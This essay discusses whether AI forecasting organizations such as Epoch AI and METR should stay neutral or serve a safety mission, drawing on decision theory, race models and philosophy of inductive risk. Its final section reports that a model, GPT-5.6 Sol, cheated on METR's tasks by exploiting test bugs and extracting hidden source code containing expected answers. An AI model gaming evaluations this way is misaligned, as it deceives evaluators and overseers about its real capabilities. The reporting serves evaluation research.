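# Should AI forecasting organizations be neutral or serve a safety mission?

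## What do AI forecasting organizations do, and what would neutrality or a safety mission require of them?

AI forecasting organizations measure or forecast progress in artificial intelligence and publish the results for others to use. Several of the best known are nonprofits, and much of their money comes from donors who want to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People now disagree about whether one such organization, Epoch AI, should stay neutral about AI or serve its donors' purpose. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that his staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organization is "decidedly neutral" on the question. Critics answer that an organization funded to reduce risk owes that purpose some loyalty.

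### What they publish, and who uses it

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It now keeps databases on training compute (the computation used to train models), AI chips, investment and data centers. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a March 2026 grant for the data center tracker from Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Epoch AI also builds benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. Its best known is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Google DeepMind engaged Epoch AI in 2026 to evaluate an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath.

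METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. On 8 May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best figure about three weeks earlier was around an hour and a half.

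The AI Futures Project publishes timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. One such level is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the expected dates slightly earlier.

Other groups ask people what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If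 the panel does agree, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, is known for one-off surveys of AI researchers. The median date for AGI in these surveys moved from 2061 to 2047 with the 2023 edition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned something or were repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Metaculus is an online platform that aggregates its users' predictions. By late 2025 it had collected more than 1.9 million predictions on over 10,000 questions.

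AI forecasting organizations have readers in government, AI companies and investment firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence for policymakers, uses Epoch AI's estimates of AI companies' revenue. The EU AI Office has consulted Epoch AI and pays METR for technical assistance. Epoch AI's clients also include the British government, OpenAI, xAI, the investment firm Bridgewater and an arm of Sequoia Capital. The same research may therefore reach both regulators considering restrictions and investors deciding what to build.

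The organizations also use each other's work. The AI Futures Project built its forecasting model around METR's time horizons, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict them, and METR engaged Epoch AI in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark. An error or slant in one measurement could therefore affect several forecasts that look independent.

### Six organizations compared

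The six organizations differ most on funding and policy. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes, METR's founder, had earlier described it in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* as open to such donations within limits. The AI Futures Project states its purpose most fully on its fundraising page, *AI Futures Project*, where it also says it is preparing policy recommendations. AI Impacts names its funders on a donation page that still describes its needs for 2023, so the list may be out of date.

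Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* and Metaculus's description of itself name no donors, but Open Philanthropy's records identify it as one funder of both. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a grant for the expert panel, and it lists five grants to Metaculus.

| Organization | Main output | Stated purpose, in its own words | Main funders | Does it recommend policy? |
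|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Databases, benchmarks, model evaluations | "to improve society's understanding of the drivers, progress, and impact of artificial intelligence" | Coefficient Giving; smaller donors; paid work for companies and governments | No, by stated rule |
| METR | Time horizons, risk assessments, incident investigations | To publish evidence on AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes" | The Audacious Project, foundations, individual donors | In part: proposals on developers' safeguards and on informing the public |
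| AI Futures Project | Timelines, scenarios, wargames | To help people "take action and steer us in a better direction" | Survival and Flourishing Fund; one major individual donor | Yes, to US policymakers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panels of experts and superforecasters | "advances the science of forecasting to improve decision-making on high-stakes issues" | Coefficient Giving, by the grantmaker's records | It forecasts the effects of policies, to identify the most promising |
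| AI Impacts | Surveys of AI researchers, research reports | "to improve our understanding of the likely impacts of human-level artificial intelligence" | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, private donors | None stated; policymakers are among its intended readers |
| Metaculus | Aggregated public forecasts | "to improve human reasoning and coordination on topics of global importance" | Coefficient Giving, by the grantmaker's records; paid partnerships | None stated |

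The last column leaves out some fine distinctions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), several of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked respondents to predict how six policies would affect economic growth and employment, and also whether they favored each one. About 72% of economists backed worker retraining and about 14% backed a job guarantee. Publishing those figures only reports other people's preferences, but a legislator may still read them as advice.

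### Three kinds of neutrality

People who argue about whether Epoch AI is neutral often mean different things by "neutral." Neutral reporting means publishing findings regardless of which side they help. Policy neutrality means making no recommendations about laws or policy. Acceleration means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, whether or not on purpose. An organization is neutral about acceleration if it has no institutional view on whether faster AI is good and doesn't choose or refuse projects based on whether they would speed up AI.

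Epoch AI claims all three. Its policy neutrality still allows it to discuss laws. It gives the example of a rule that applies only to developers who train models with more than a threshold amount of computation. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and point out that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold. It would not advise a government on whether to keep the number small. Its staff may give their personal opinions.

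METR shows that an organization can report neutrally while having a safety mission, meaning a stated purpose of reducing the risk of catastrophe from AI. *Why donate?* lists among METR's achievements a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. That finding is more welcome to people who think AI is overhyped than to people who fear it, though one such result doesn't show that METR reports neutrally as a habit.

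The AI Futures Project has openly given up policy neutrality. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario illustrating what it recommends to US policymakers. The project can still forecast honestly, but advocacy can take staff time away from forecasting even if it doesn't change the forecasts. The authors said that the rush to publish *Plan A*, along with a post on regulation and changes to their model, had delayed the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

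Other combinations are possible. An institute could take no position on any law but refuse all work for AI developers because it wants AI to arrive later. Another could have no view on how soon AI should arrive but urge governments to require safety audits. A third could take no position on either question but skew its numbers to please a client. The usual protection against skewed numbers is editorial independence, the power to choose topics and publish findings without a funder's approval. Sevilla's 2025 statement listed five questions that Epoch AI considers before it takes on a partner. The current list has six, and the added question is whether Epoch AI will have full editorial independence over what can be published.

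None of the six questions asks whether a project will speed AI up. Suppose that a project adds $u$ to public understanding and brings advanced AI forward by $a$ months. An organization could rank its options by

$$u - \lambda a,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight it puts on acceleration. People who fear faster AI want $\lambda$ above zero, people who want AI sooner want it below zero, and neutrality about acceleration sets it at exactly zero. (This leaves out fees, staff time and much else.) Honest reporting is compatible with any value of $\lambda$, so proof that Epoch AI's data are accurate would not settle whether zero is the right weight. Nor does zero weight mean zero effect. Epoch AI accepts that many of its projects may help advance the state of the art.

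### Why some want AI slower and others want it faster

Those who want AI slowed mostly worry about losing control of it. METR warns that humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people and pursue conflicting goals, and that events could move too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. Delay would allow more time for research and rules. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, counts "speed limits" and off-switches for AI among his priorities, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. People who want AI sooner point to potential benefits such as medical advances and economic growth. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected US growth of around 4% a year if AI progress is rapid, against 2.5% in respondents' overall forecast, though they also expected a good many people to leave the labor force. Rivalry is another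 argument against slowing down. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, executives at a fictional company resist freezing a suspect system because China is two months behind, according to a video summary played on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Much of the disagreement depends on how likely catastrophe is, whether anyone would use the extra time well, and whether competitors would slow down too. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, and thinks a delay would cut it noticeably, will give up a lot of growth for that delay, but the same person would probably choose the growth if they put the chance at one in a hundred thousand.

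### Four demands a safety mission could make

Mission loyalty means letting the safety mission limit what an organization and its people do. A mission statement alone doesn't impose such limits. The limits could apply in four places.

An organization loyal to a safety mission would treat the acceleration of AI development as a reason against a project or, under a stricter rule, refuse any project that caused it. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is an obvious example, since a benchmark that informs the public can also give developers a target. The stricter rule would also affect much of Epoch AI's ordinary research. For example, Epoch AI has studied what might stop developers from building ever larger AI systems, and engineers can use that work as easily as regulators can.

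Critics could also make demands about what an organization tells the public about risk. METR explains on its website why it thinks loss of control is possible, and doing so doesn't change its measurements. An organization can report neutrally while publishing a frank account of the danger alongside accurate numbers. Critics can consistently ask for this without also asking the organization to suppress a finding because it might encourage investors, which would be incompatible with neutral reporting.

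An organization with a safety mission could require its staff to share that mission. Sevilla took the opposite position, saying that Epoch AI is glad to employ people with different beliefs about AI for as long as their paths fit its mission of public understanding. The AI Futures Project's team has a good deal of shared background, whether or not anyone there tests for belief. One research lead founded an AI safety advocacy group, the managing director used to run an AI safety fellowship, and the executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI and called for more transparency from AI companies.

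The last demand, about what people do after they leave, is the hardest to enforce. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating work. A critic who welcomes Apollo and condemns Mechanize objects to what some people do after leaving, not to departures in general. An employer can set terms for the use of work done on its payroll, and Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI might negotiate such deals. To restrict what former employees do next, it would have to bind people it no longer pays. Kokotajlo faced a restriction of this kind when he left OpenAI. He refused to promise not to disparage the company, which cost him equity worth millions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours. A promise not to criticize a former employer differs from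 a promise not to found a certain kind of company, but both limit a person's freedom after the job has ended.

An organization could accept one of these demands and reject the others. For example, it might refuse to build benchmarks for AI developers but still hire people who think the fear of AI is overblown.

### Chronology of the dispute over Epoch AI

- June 2022: Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, makes the earliest grant on Epoch AI's list of funders.
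- April 2023: Coefficient Giving makes a further general-support grant, and another follows a year later.
- 2024–2025: Epoch AI develops FrontierMath for OpenAI, and at first discloses OpenAI's funding only to those contributors who ask.
- March 2025: Coefficient Giving pays Epoch AI for improvements to FrontierMath.
- By June 2025: Besiroglu and three other employees leave Epoch AI to found Mechanize.
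- 5 June 2025: Sevilla publishes *What is Epoch?*, in which he calls the handling of the FrontierMath disclosure a mistake and declares Epoch AI neutral on whether advancing AI is good.
- May 2026: The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its first listed grant to Epoch AI.
- 2026: OpenAI engages Epoch AI again, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a newer problem set.
- October 2026: Coefficient Giving makes its largest listed grant to Epoch AI, about $22.7 million in general support.

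## Why might an organization that tracks AI progress stay neutral about speeding it up?

When Sevilla published *What is Epoch?* in June 2025, four colleagues had recently left to found Mechanize. His case for neutrality is short, and it comes down to three premises:

1. If people know more about AI, they will make better decisions about it on average.
2. Data can inform everyone only if people on every side of the debate trust it.
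3. If Epoch AI took a position on whether AI should arrive sooner, people on the other side would trust its data less.

It follows that Epoch AI should take no position. Sevilla states the claim about better decisions directly but only implies the claims about trust, when he writes that Epoch AI provides "a unique service of informing everyone" without pushing an agenda.

This argument doesn't quite justify what Epoch AI does. The need for trust is a reason not to announce a view on acceleration, but not obviously a reason to ignore acceleration when choosing projects. An organization could turn down a benchmark that would speed AI up without publishing its views on the subject. Sevilla must also assume that refusing work on this ground would itself look like taking a side. That is plausible for an organization that lists its clients and explains how it picks them, but most people who read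 a chart never learn which projects its makers turned down.

### What Epoch AI will and won't do

In his statement, Sevilla commits Epoch AI to continuing projects whether they speed AI up or slow it down, as long as they are mainly meant to help the public understand AI. He therefore judges a benchmark mainly by whether the public will learn from it. He took on FrontierMath because a very hard mathematics test would help show whether AI can solve novel reasoning problems.

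Epoch AI's test concerns a project's purpose and allows side effects. It resembles the doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy, which permits a person to cause a harm that they foresee but don't intend, usually only if the good is large enough to justify it. Epoch AI's test has no such condition, so a project that taught the public a little and brought advanced AI forward by a year would pass if its purpose was to teach.

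Besides reporting neutrally, Epoch AI has made commitments meant to keep its data trustworthy. It plans to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to FrontierMath, and Sevilla accepts that this reduced confidence in its models' scores. He was wary of testing models before their release because nondisclosure agreements might stop Epoch AI from sharing what it learned.

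Epoch AI's *Funders* adds that the organization does no lobbying. It also discloses that Epoch AI holds semiconductor and AI stocks in a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The hedge is sensible, but it gives an organization with no view on acceleration a financial interest in AI companies doing well.

### Who trusts the data

The best evidence for Sevilla's claims about trust is the range of people who use Epoch AI's work. He has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both rely heavily on it, though he disagrees with their perspectives. *Situational Awareness* is a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that the United States must reach superintelligence before China does. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, that race leads to human extinction. Epoch AI's donors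 also differ in their views. In January 2025 it received $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, who wants speed limits on AI, and $200,000 from Aschenbrenner for a benchmark pilot.

These examples are limited evidence that neutrality earns trust. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project disagree about what to do, but both expect very fast progress, so their reliance on Epoch AI shows little about whether someone who thinks AI is overhyped would trust it. Neutrality also may not be why they trust it. METR has an openly stated safety mission, and other forecasters still build on its time horizons. Perhaps readers care more about whether they can check the numbers. Experiments on credibility are a better test of that than a list of users.

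### Why free information helps a single decision-maker

A theorem supports the claim that better-informed people make better decisions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower a rational decision-maker's expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and identifies forerunners in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

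Suppose that exactly one of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true, and that act $j$ has payoff $u_{ij}$ if it is $H_i$. Before acting, the decision-maker can see the result $E_k$ of an experiment that costs nothing. Good's theorem is that

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side is the expected payoff of the best act chosen before learning the result. The left-hand side is the expected payoff when the decision-maker learns the result first and then picks the best act. She could ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, so she can't expect to do worse. She expects to do better unless one act is best whatever the result.

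Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for advanced AI, which has a 0.3 probability of arriving soon. (The numbers here and in the examples below are invented.) Preparing brings a loss of 4 whatever happens, while waiting brings a loss of 10 if AI arrives soon and none otherwise. Without a forecast, the government should wait, with an expected loss of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. With a perfect forecast, it prepares only when AI is coming soon, and its expected loss falls to $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$.

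Even an imperfect forecast can help. One that is right 80% of the time, whether AI is near or far, cuts the expected loss to about 2.1. A forecast that is right only 55% of the time doesn't help, because its warning would raise the chance of early AI to only about 34%, and preparing is worthwhile only above 40%.

The theorem assumes, though, that the government knows how good the forecast is. If the government mistook the 55% forecast for a perfect one, its expected loss would rise to about 3.3, worse than with no forecast at all. A forecast's usefulness therefore depends partly on honest error bars.

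Good also measures success by the decision-maker's own goals. The founders of Mechanize knew Epoch AI's data better than almost anyone and presumably think starting the company was a good decision, but someone who fears faster AI will think it was a terrible one. Information helps people get what they want, and whether that is good for everyone else depends on what they want.

Another assumption is that forecasting AI doesn't affect when it arrives, but a benchmark may speed AI up. Suppose the government can get its perfect forecast only from a benchmark that developers also use as a target, and that this raises the chance of early AI from 0.3 to $q$. The expected loss is now $4q$, which is below the original 3 as long as $q$ is below 0.75, so the benchmark could more than double the chance of early AI and still be worth building.

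But this assumes the government can buy complete protection for 4. If preparing only halved the damage, the total loss from early AI would be 9 even with a warning, and the benchmark would be worth building only if $q$ were below one third. The case for an accelerating benchmark is therefore much stronger if society can act effectively on the warning.

### Why public information can hurt rivals

Good's theorem covers one decision-maker. When several people respond to the same information, they also respond to each other, and its guarantee no longer holds. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two manufacturers of the same product. They earn equal profits if they choose their output at the same time, but if one chooses first and the other can see the choice, the first produces more and the second has to cut back.

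For example, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If they choose in turn, the leader makes 6 units and earns 18, while the follower makes 3 and earns 9, so having more information leaves the follower worse off.

Information can also hurt everyone at once. Suppose two AI developers each choose between keeping a steady pace and racing. AI is near with probability 0.3 and far with probability 0.7, and the developers' payoffs are as follows.

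| Choices | AI is near | AI is far | Average without a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steady | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 5, other 0 | Racer 1, other 3 | Racer 2.2, other 2.1 |
| Both race | 1 each | 0 each | 0.3 each |

Without a forecast, each developer does better by staying steady than by racing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 3 rather than 2.2 if the other stays steady, and 2.1 rather than 0.3 if the other races. So both stay steady and get 3.

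If someone then publishes a perfect forecast, nothing changes when AI is far, and each developer still gets 3. When AI is near, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1. Their average payoff falls to $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 3 = 2.4$. Both would be better off on average if the forecast were not published, even though it is accurate and free.

The forecaster can't fix this by publishing only the reassuring results. If it announces when AI is far and keeps quiet when AI is near, developers will infer from its silence that AI is near and race anyway. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the general point that information can have negative value among rivals. It describes a difficulty like the forecaster's for an AI that observes a hidden fact and can verifiably disclose it. In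 the paper's examples, the AI has an incentive to disclose the fact after observing it, so a promise of silence isn't credible. The AI would have to commit, before observing the fact, to communicating nothing useful.

For a forecasting organization, the equivalent would be declining to do a study. The organization could still report neutrally, since it would not be hiding a result. But if it declined because the study might start a race, it would not be neutral about speeding up AI.

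### Which example is closer to AI?

The government example fits AI if the main readers of a forecast are public bodies that understand its limits, want roughly what the public wants, and can still respond usefully to a warning. Producing the forecast also must not speed up AI progress much.

The race example needs different conditions. The developers must start out thinking that AI is probably far off, but be unsure, and learn how near it is from the published forecast. Each must gain by racing when AI is near, and they must have no way to hold each other to a steady pace.

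This last condition matters a lot. If the payoffs stay the same but the probability that AI is near is 0.8, both developers race even without a forecast, for an average payoff of 0.8. A public forecast raises that average to 1.4 because it lets them slow down when AI is far off. Something like this happened in the Second World War, when American officials did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the American bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. AI companies are already competing hard, so their situation may be closer to this one than to the one in which a forecast starts the race.

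The effect of publication also depends on what developers already know. Sevilla argues for collecting data because, by default, a few people working closely on the technology will hold most of the information about AI, while policymakers, journalists and others get a limited and delayed view. If both developers in the example already know whether AI is near, publication doesn't change what they do but still warns the government.

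If only one developer knows whether AI is near, it races when AI is near and averages 3.6, while its uninformed rival stays steady and averages 2.1. Publication brings both to 2.4, which slightly helps the uninformed developer but lowers the total.

More detailed models of the race also give conflicting results about publication. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each give up some capability for safety. The team with the most capability left builds AI first, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster is. In one case, two teams each regard the other's success as no better than disaster, their capabilities are drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, and full safety uses up 1 unit of capability. The paper's formulas put the risk of disaster at zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, about 33% if each knows only its own,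 and about 42% if both capabilities are public.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, two states that discover they are far apart compete less, while two that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger unless a small lead makes victory very likely, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. They regard complete ignorance as a lower bound on what real states would know, so the more realistic comparison is between private and public knowledge.

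That is good news for Epoch AI, but Emery-Xu and his coauthors expect small leads to be most decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and many new AI models are improved versions of their predecessors.

Economists have had a related debate about whether more precise public information can do harm. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 2002 that it can when people want to match each other's actions as well as to be right. According to *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022), Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this happens only in very special circumstances. A widely read AI forecast could do this kind of harm if companies and investors followed it mainly because they expected everyone else to.

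Sevilla's first premise therefore depends on who learns most from Epoch AI's work, which is uncertain and varies between projects. The premise seems more plausible for the databases on chips and data centers, because AI companies already know what they have built and governments often don't. It seems less plausible for FrontierMath, because OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and presumably expected to learn something that it could not learn as easily by itself. The words "on average" also obscure how much is at stake in each decision, since many slightly better investment decisions might not make up for one decision to race.

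### The comparison with climate science

The best-known precedent for Epoch AI's rule against policy recommendations is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC's governing principles required its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" but allowed them to deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies (IPCC, 1998). The IPCC (2010) later said it aimed to provide information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

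According to *Policy directed by science*, the IPCC's authors on mitigation like to compare themselves to mapmakers. They may lay out the options for governments, but they don't tell them which to choose. Epoch AI is similarly willing to estimate how many developers a law would cover without advising for or against it.

The IPCC is a precedent for neutrality about policy, but much less so for neutrality about acceleration. Its principles direct it to assess the risk of human-induced climate change and the options for adaptation and mitigation, and to support the work of the United Nations climate treaty. It has no view on a carbon tax, but its remit presupposes that warming is a danger. A comparable AI body would recommend no laws but would still treat catastrophe from AI as a risk to reduce. Epoch AI, by contrast, has no institutional view on whether advancing AI is good or bad.

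The two bodies also do different work. The IPCC assesses published research and makes no climate measurements of its own, whereas Epoch AI builds tests and runs AI models on them. The IPCC's reports don't help anyone emit more, but an AI developer can use a good benchmark to find out where its model is weak. The IPCC would be in Epoch AI's position if an oil company commissioned it to design a better test for drilling equipment, and it could accept that work and still recommend no policy.

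## Can a forecast be separated from the values of the people who make it?

Epoch AI's case for neutrality assumes that people can measure AI progress without their hopes and fears affecting the answer. Philosophers of science have argued about a general version of this assumption since the mid-20th century. Much of the argument concerns inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, weighed by the harm each error does. Even an honest scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim, because the evidence alone can't determine where that threshold should be.

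### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because no evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, most people would demand far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

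AI forecasting organizations can face the same problem. Suppose one of them must decide whether to announce that a dangerous capability has arrived. Let $p$ be the probability that it has, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. The expected cost of announcing is $(1-p)F$, and the expected cost of silence is $pM$. Announcing is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Now suppose that two organizations both put the probability at 40% but disagree about the costs. (The numbers are invented.)

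| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Announces above | Expected cost of announcing at 40% | Expected cost of silence at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First organization | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Second organization | 3 | 1 | 75% | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The first organization makes the announcement and the second doesn't. Perhaps the first fears that nobody will prepare for an attack, while the second fears that a false alarm will lead to a bad law and make people ignore the next warning. Someone who saw only what they announced would think they disagreed about AI, but they disagree only about which mistake is worse.

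### Choices made before the conclusion

Rudner focused on the moment when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) argues that scientists run a similar risk of error earlier, when they choose a method, describe their evidence and interpret it.

Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats for two years and then examined their livers for tumors. Pathologists have classified the slides from the female rats at least three times, with different results each time. In 1990 the paper industry had seven pathologists re-examine the slides, using new standards meant to make classification clearer. They still couldn't agree, so they voted. The result made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation.

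A pathologist can miss cancers by treating every borderline growth as harmless, or exaggerate the danger by treating them all as malignant. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help, because either tendency would then affect the dosed and undosed rats alike. But the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognize slides from those rats, and most of the borderline cases were among them.

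Choosing a method involves a similar trade-off. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more misses. A larger study can reduce both, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost around $3 million.

The results were also hard to interpret. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which might mean that the dose was safe. But with only 50 rats at each dose, the study couldn't have detected a one-percentage-point increase, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that didn't.

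Douglas doesn't think this entitles scientists to believe what they like. Values help decide which errors to risk when the evidence is uncertain, but wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. She points out that the public never hears about many of these early choices, so policymakers can't correct for them later. Her argument is therefore more troubling for forecasters than Rudner's, because few people will know how an organization treated a borderline result, while anyone can see its announcements.

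### Can forecasters just publish the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a veterinarian deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give them both the probability and let each decide.

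This is good advice for an organization with varied readers. In the example above, a reader who has the second organization's costs but acts on the first organization's announcement has an expected cost of 1.8, compared with 0.4 if she does nothing. If both organizations publish only "40%", she can apply her own threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40%, which also requires deciding whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the weightiest against his view and admitted that the difficulties "may be fatal" to it, though he thought they couldn't rescue Rudner's view.

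Rudner's point always holds in principle, but in practice it matters only when the doubt about a probability is large enough to change what someone does. If one reasonable method gives 30% and another gives 50%, neither organization would act differently depending on which is right. If the methods give 8% and 40%, the first organization would announce under one and not the other, so whoever picks the method effectively makes the decision. Jeffrey's answer therefore works well for final verdicts, but much less well for the earlier choices that Douglas describes.

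### Can they hedge enough?

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) gives a better answer to Douglas. Scientists can report results under several methods, or state a result as conditional on an assumption they don't endorse. A pathologist could report one tumor count that includes borderline cases and another that excludes them. Betz also notes that scientists don't need to put a probability on everything. He cites guidance for IPCC authors to fit the form of a claim to what they know, which can range from a full probability distribution to a statement that a process is poorly understood.

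Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty could also be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. In the extreme, they can admit that they don't know. Such claims could still be false, but nobody making a decision needs to worry about that.

Betz is right that careful hedging can produce claims this secure, but the more an organization hedges, the less its readers learn. A forecast of "between 8% and 40%" doesn't help a reader whose threshold is 10%. She will ask which method the forecasters trust more, and answering her raises the original problem again. Someone also has to choose which alternatives to publish, since an analysis with ten two-way choices has 1,024 possible versions. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to find and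 state every uncertainty, but he considers freedom from values an ideal worth approaching.

Other philosophers doubt that advisers can get very close to the value-free ideal. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that science advisers must make value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons. By contrast, John (2015) argues in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* that inductive risk concerns what scientists owe their audience, and that it doesn't apply when they address the public at large. Forecasting organizations often address the public while also advising particular governments and companies.

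### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a problem much like the pathologists'. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR published the time horizon at a 50% success rate under three scoring rules.

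| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats could mislead. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success may overstate that ability, because finding the answer to a test is often easier than doing the work. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

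Publishing all three figures follows Betz's recommendation, and it showed readers uncertainty that ordinary error bars would have hidden. The interval around the standard figure stops at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates, because it doesn't include doubt about the scoring rule. The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the standard rule. At least some of the press passed on the uncertainty, including eWeek, which put it in the headline *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

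But METR still had to decide what counted as cheating and which rule to treat as standard. An organization that mainly feared missing a danger would have a reason to prefer the highest figure, whereas METR's standard rule gives the lowest. METR also noted that its prompts and the wording of its tasks could have affected how often Sol cheated, and no scoring method can remove that effect.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Drawing this conclusion is the kind of acceptance that Rudner described. METR gave no probability, so a reader who would want a warning if there were a 10% chance that the conclusion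 was wrong can't tell whether METR thought the chance was lower than that.

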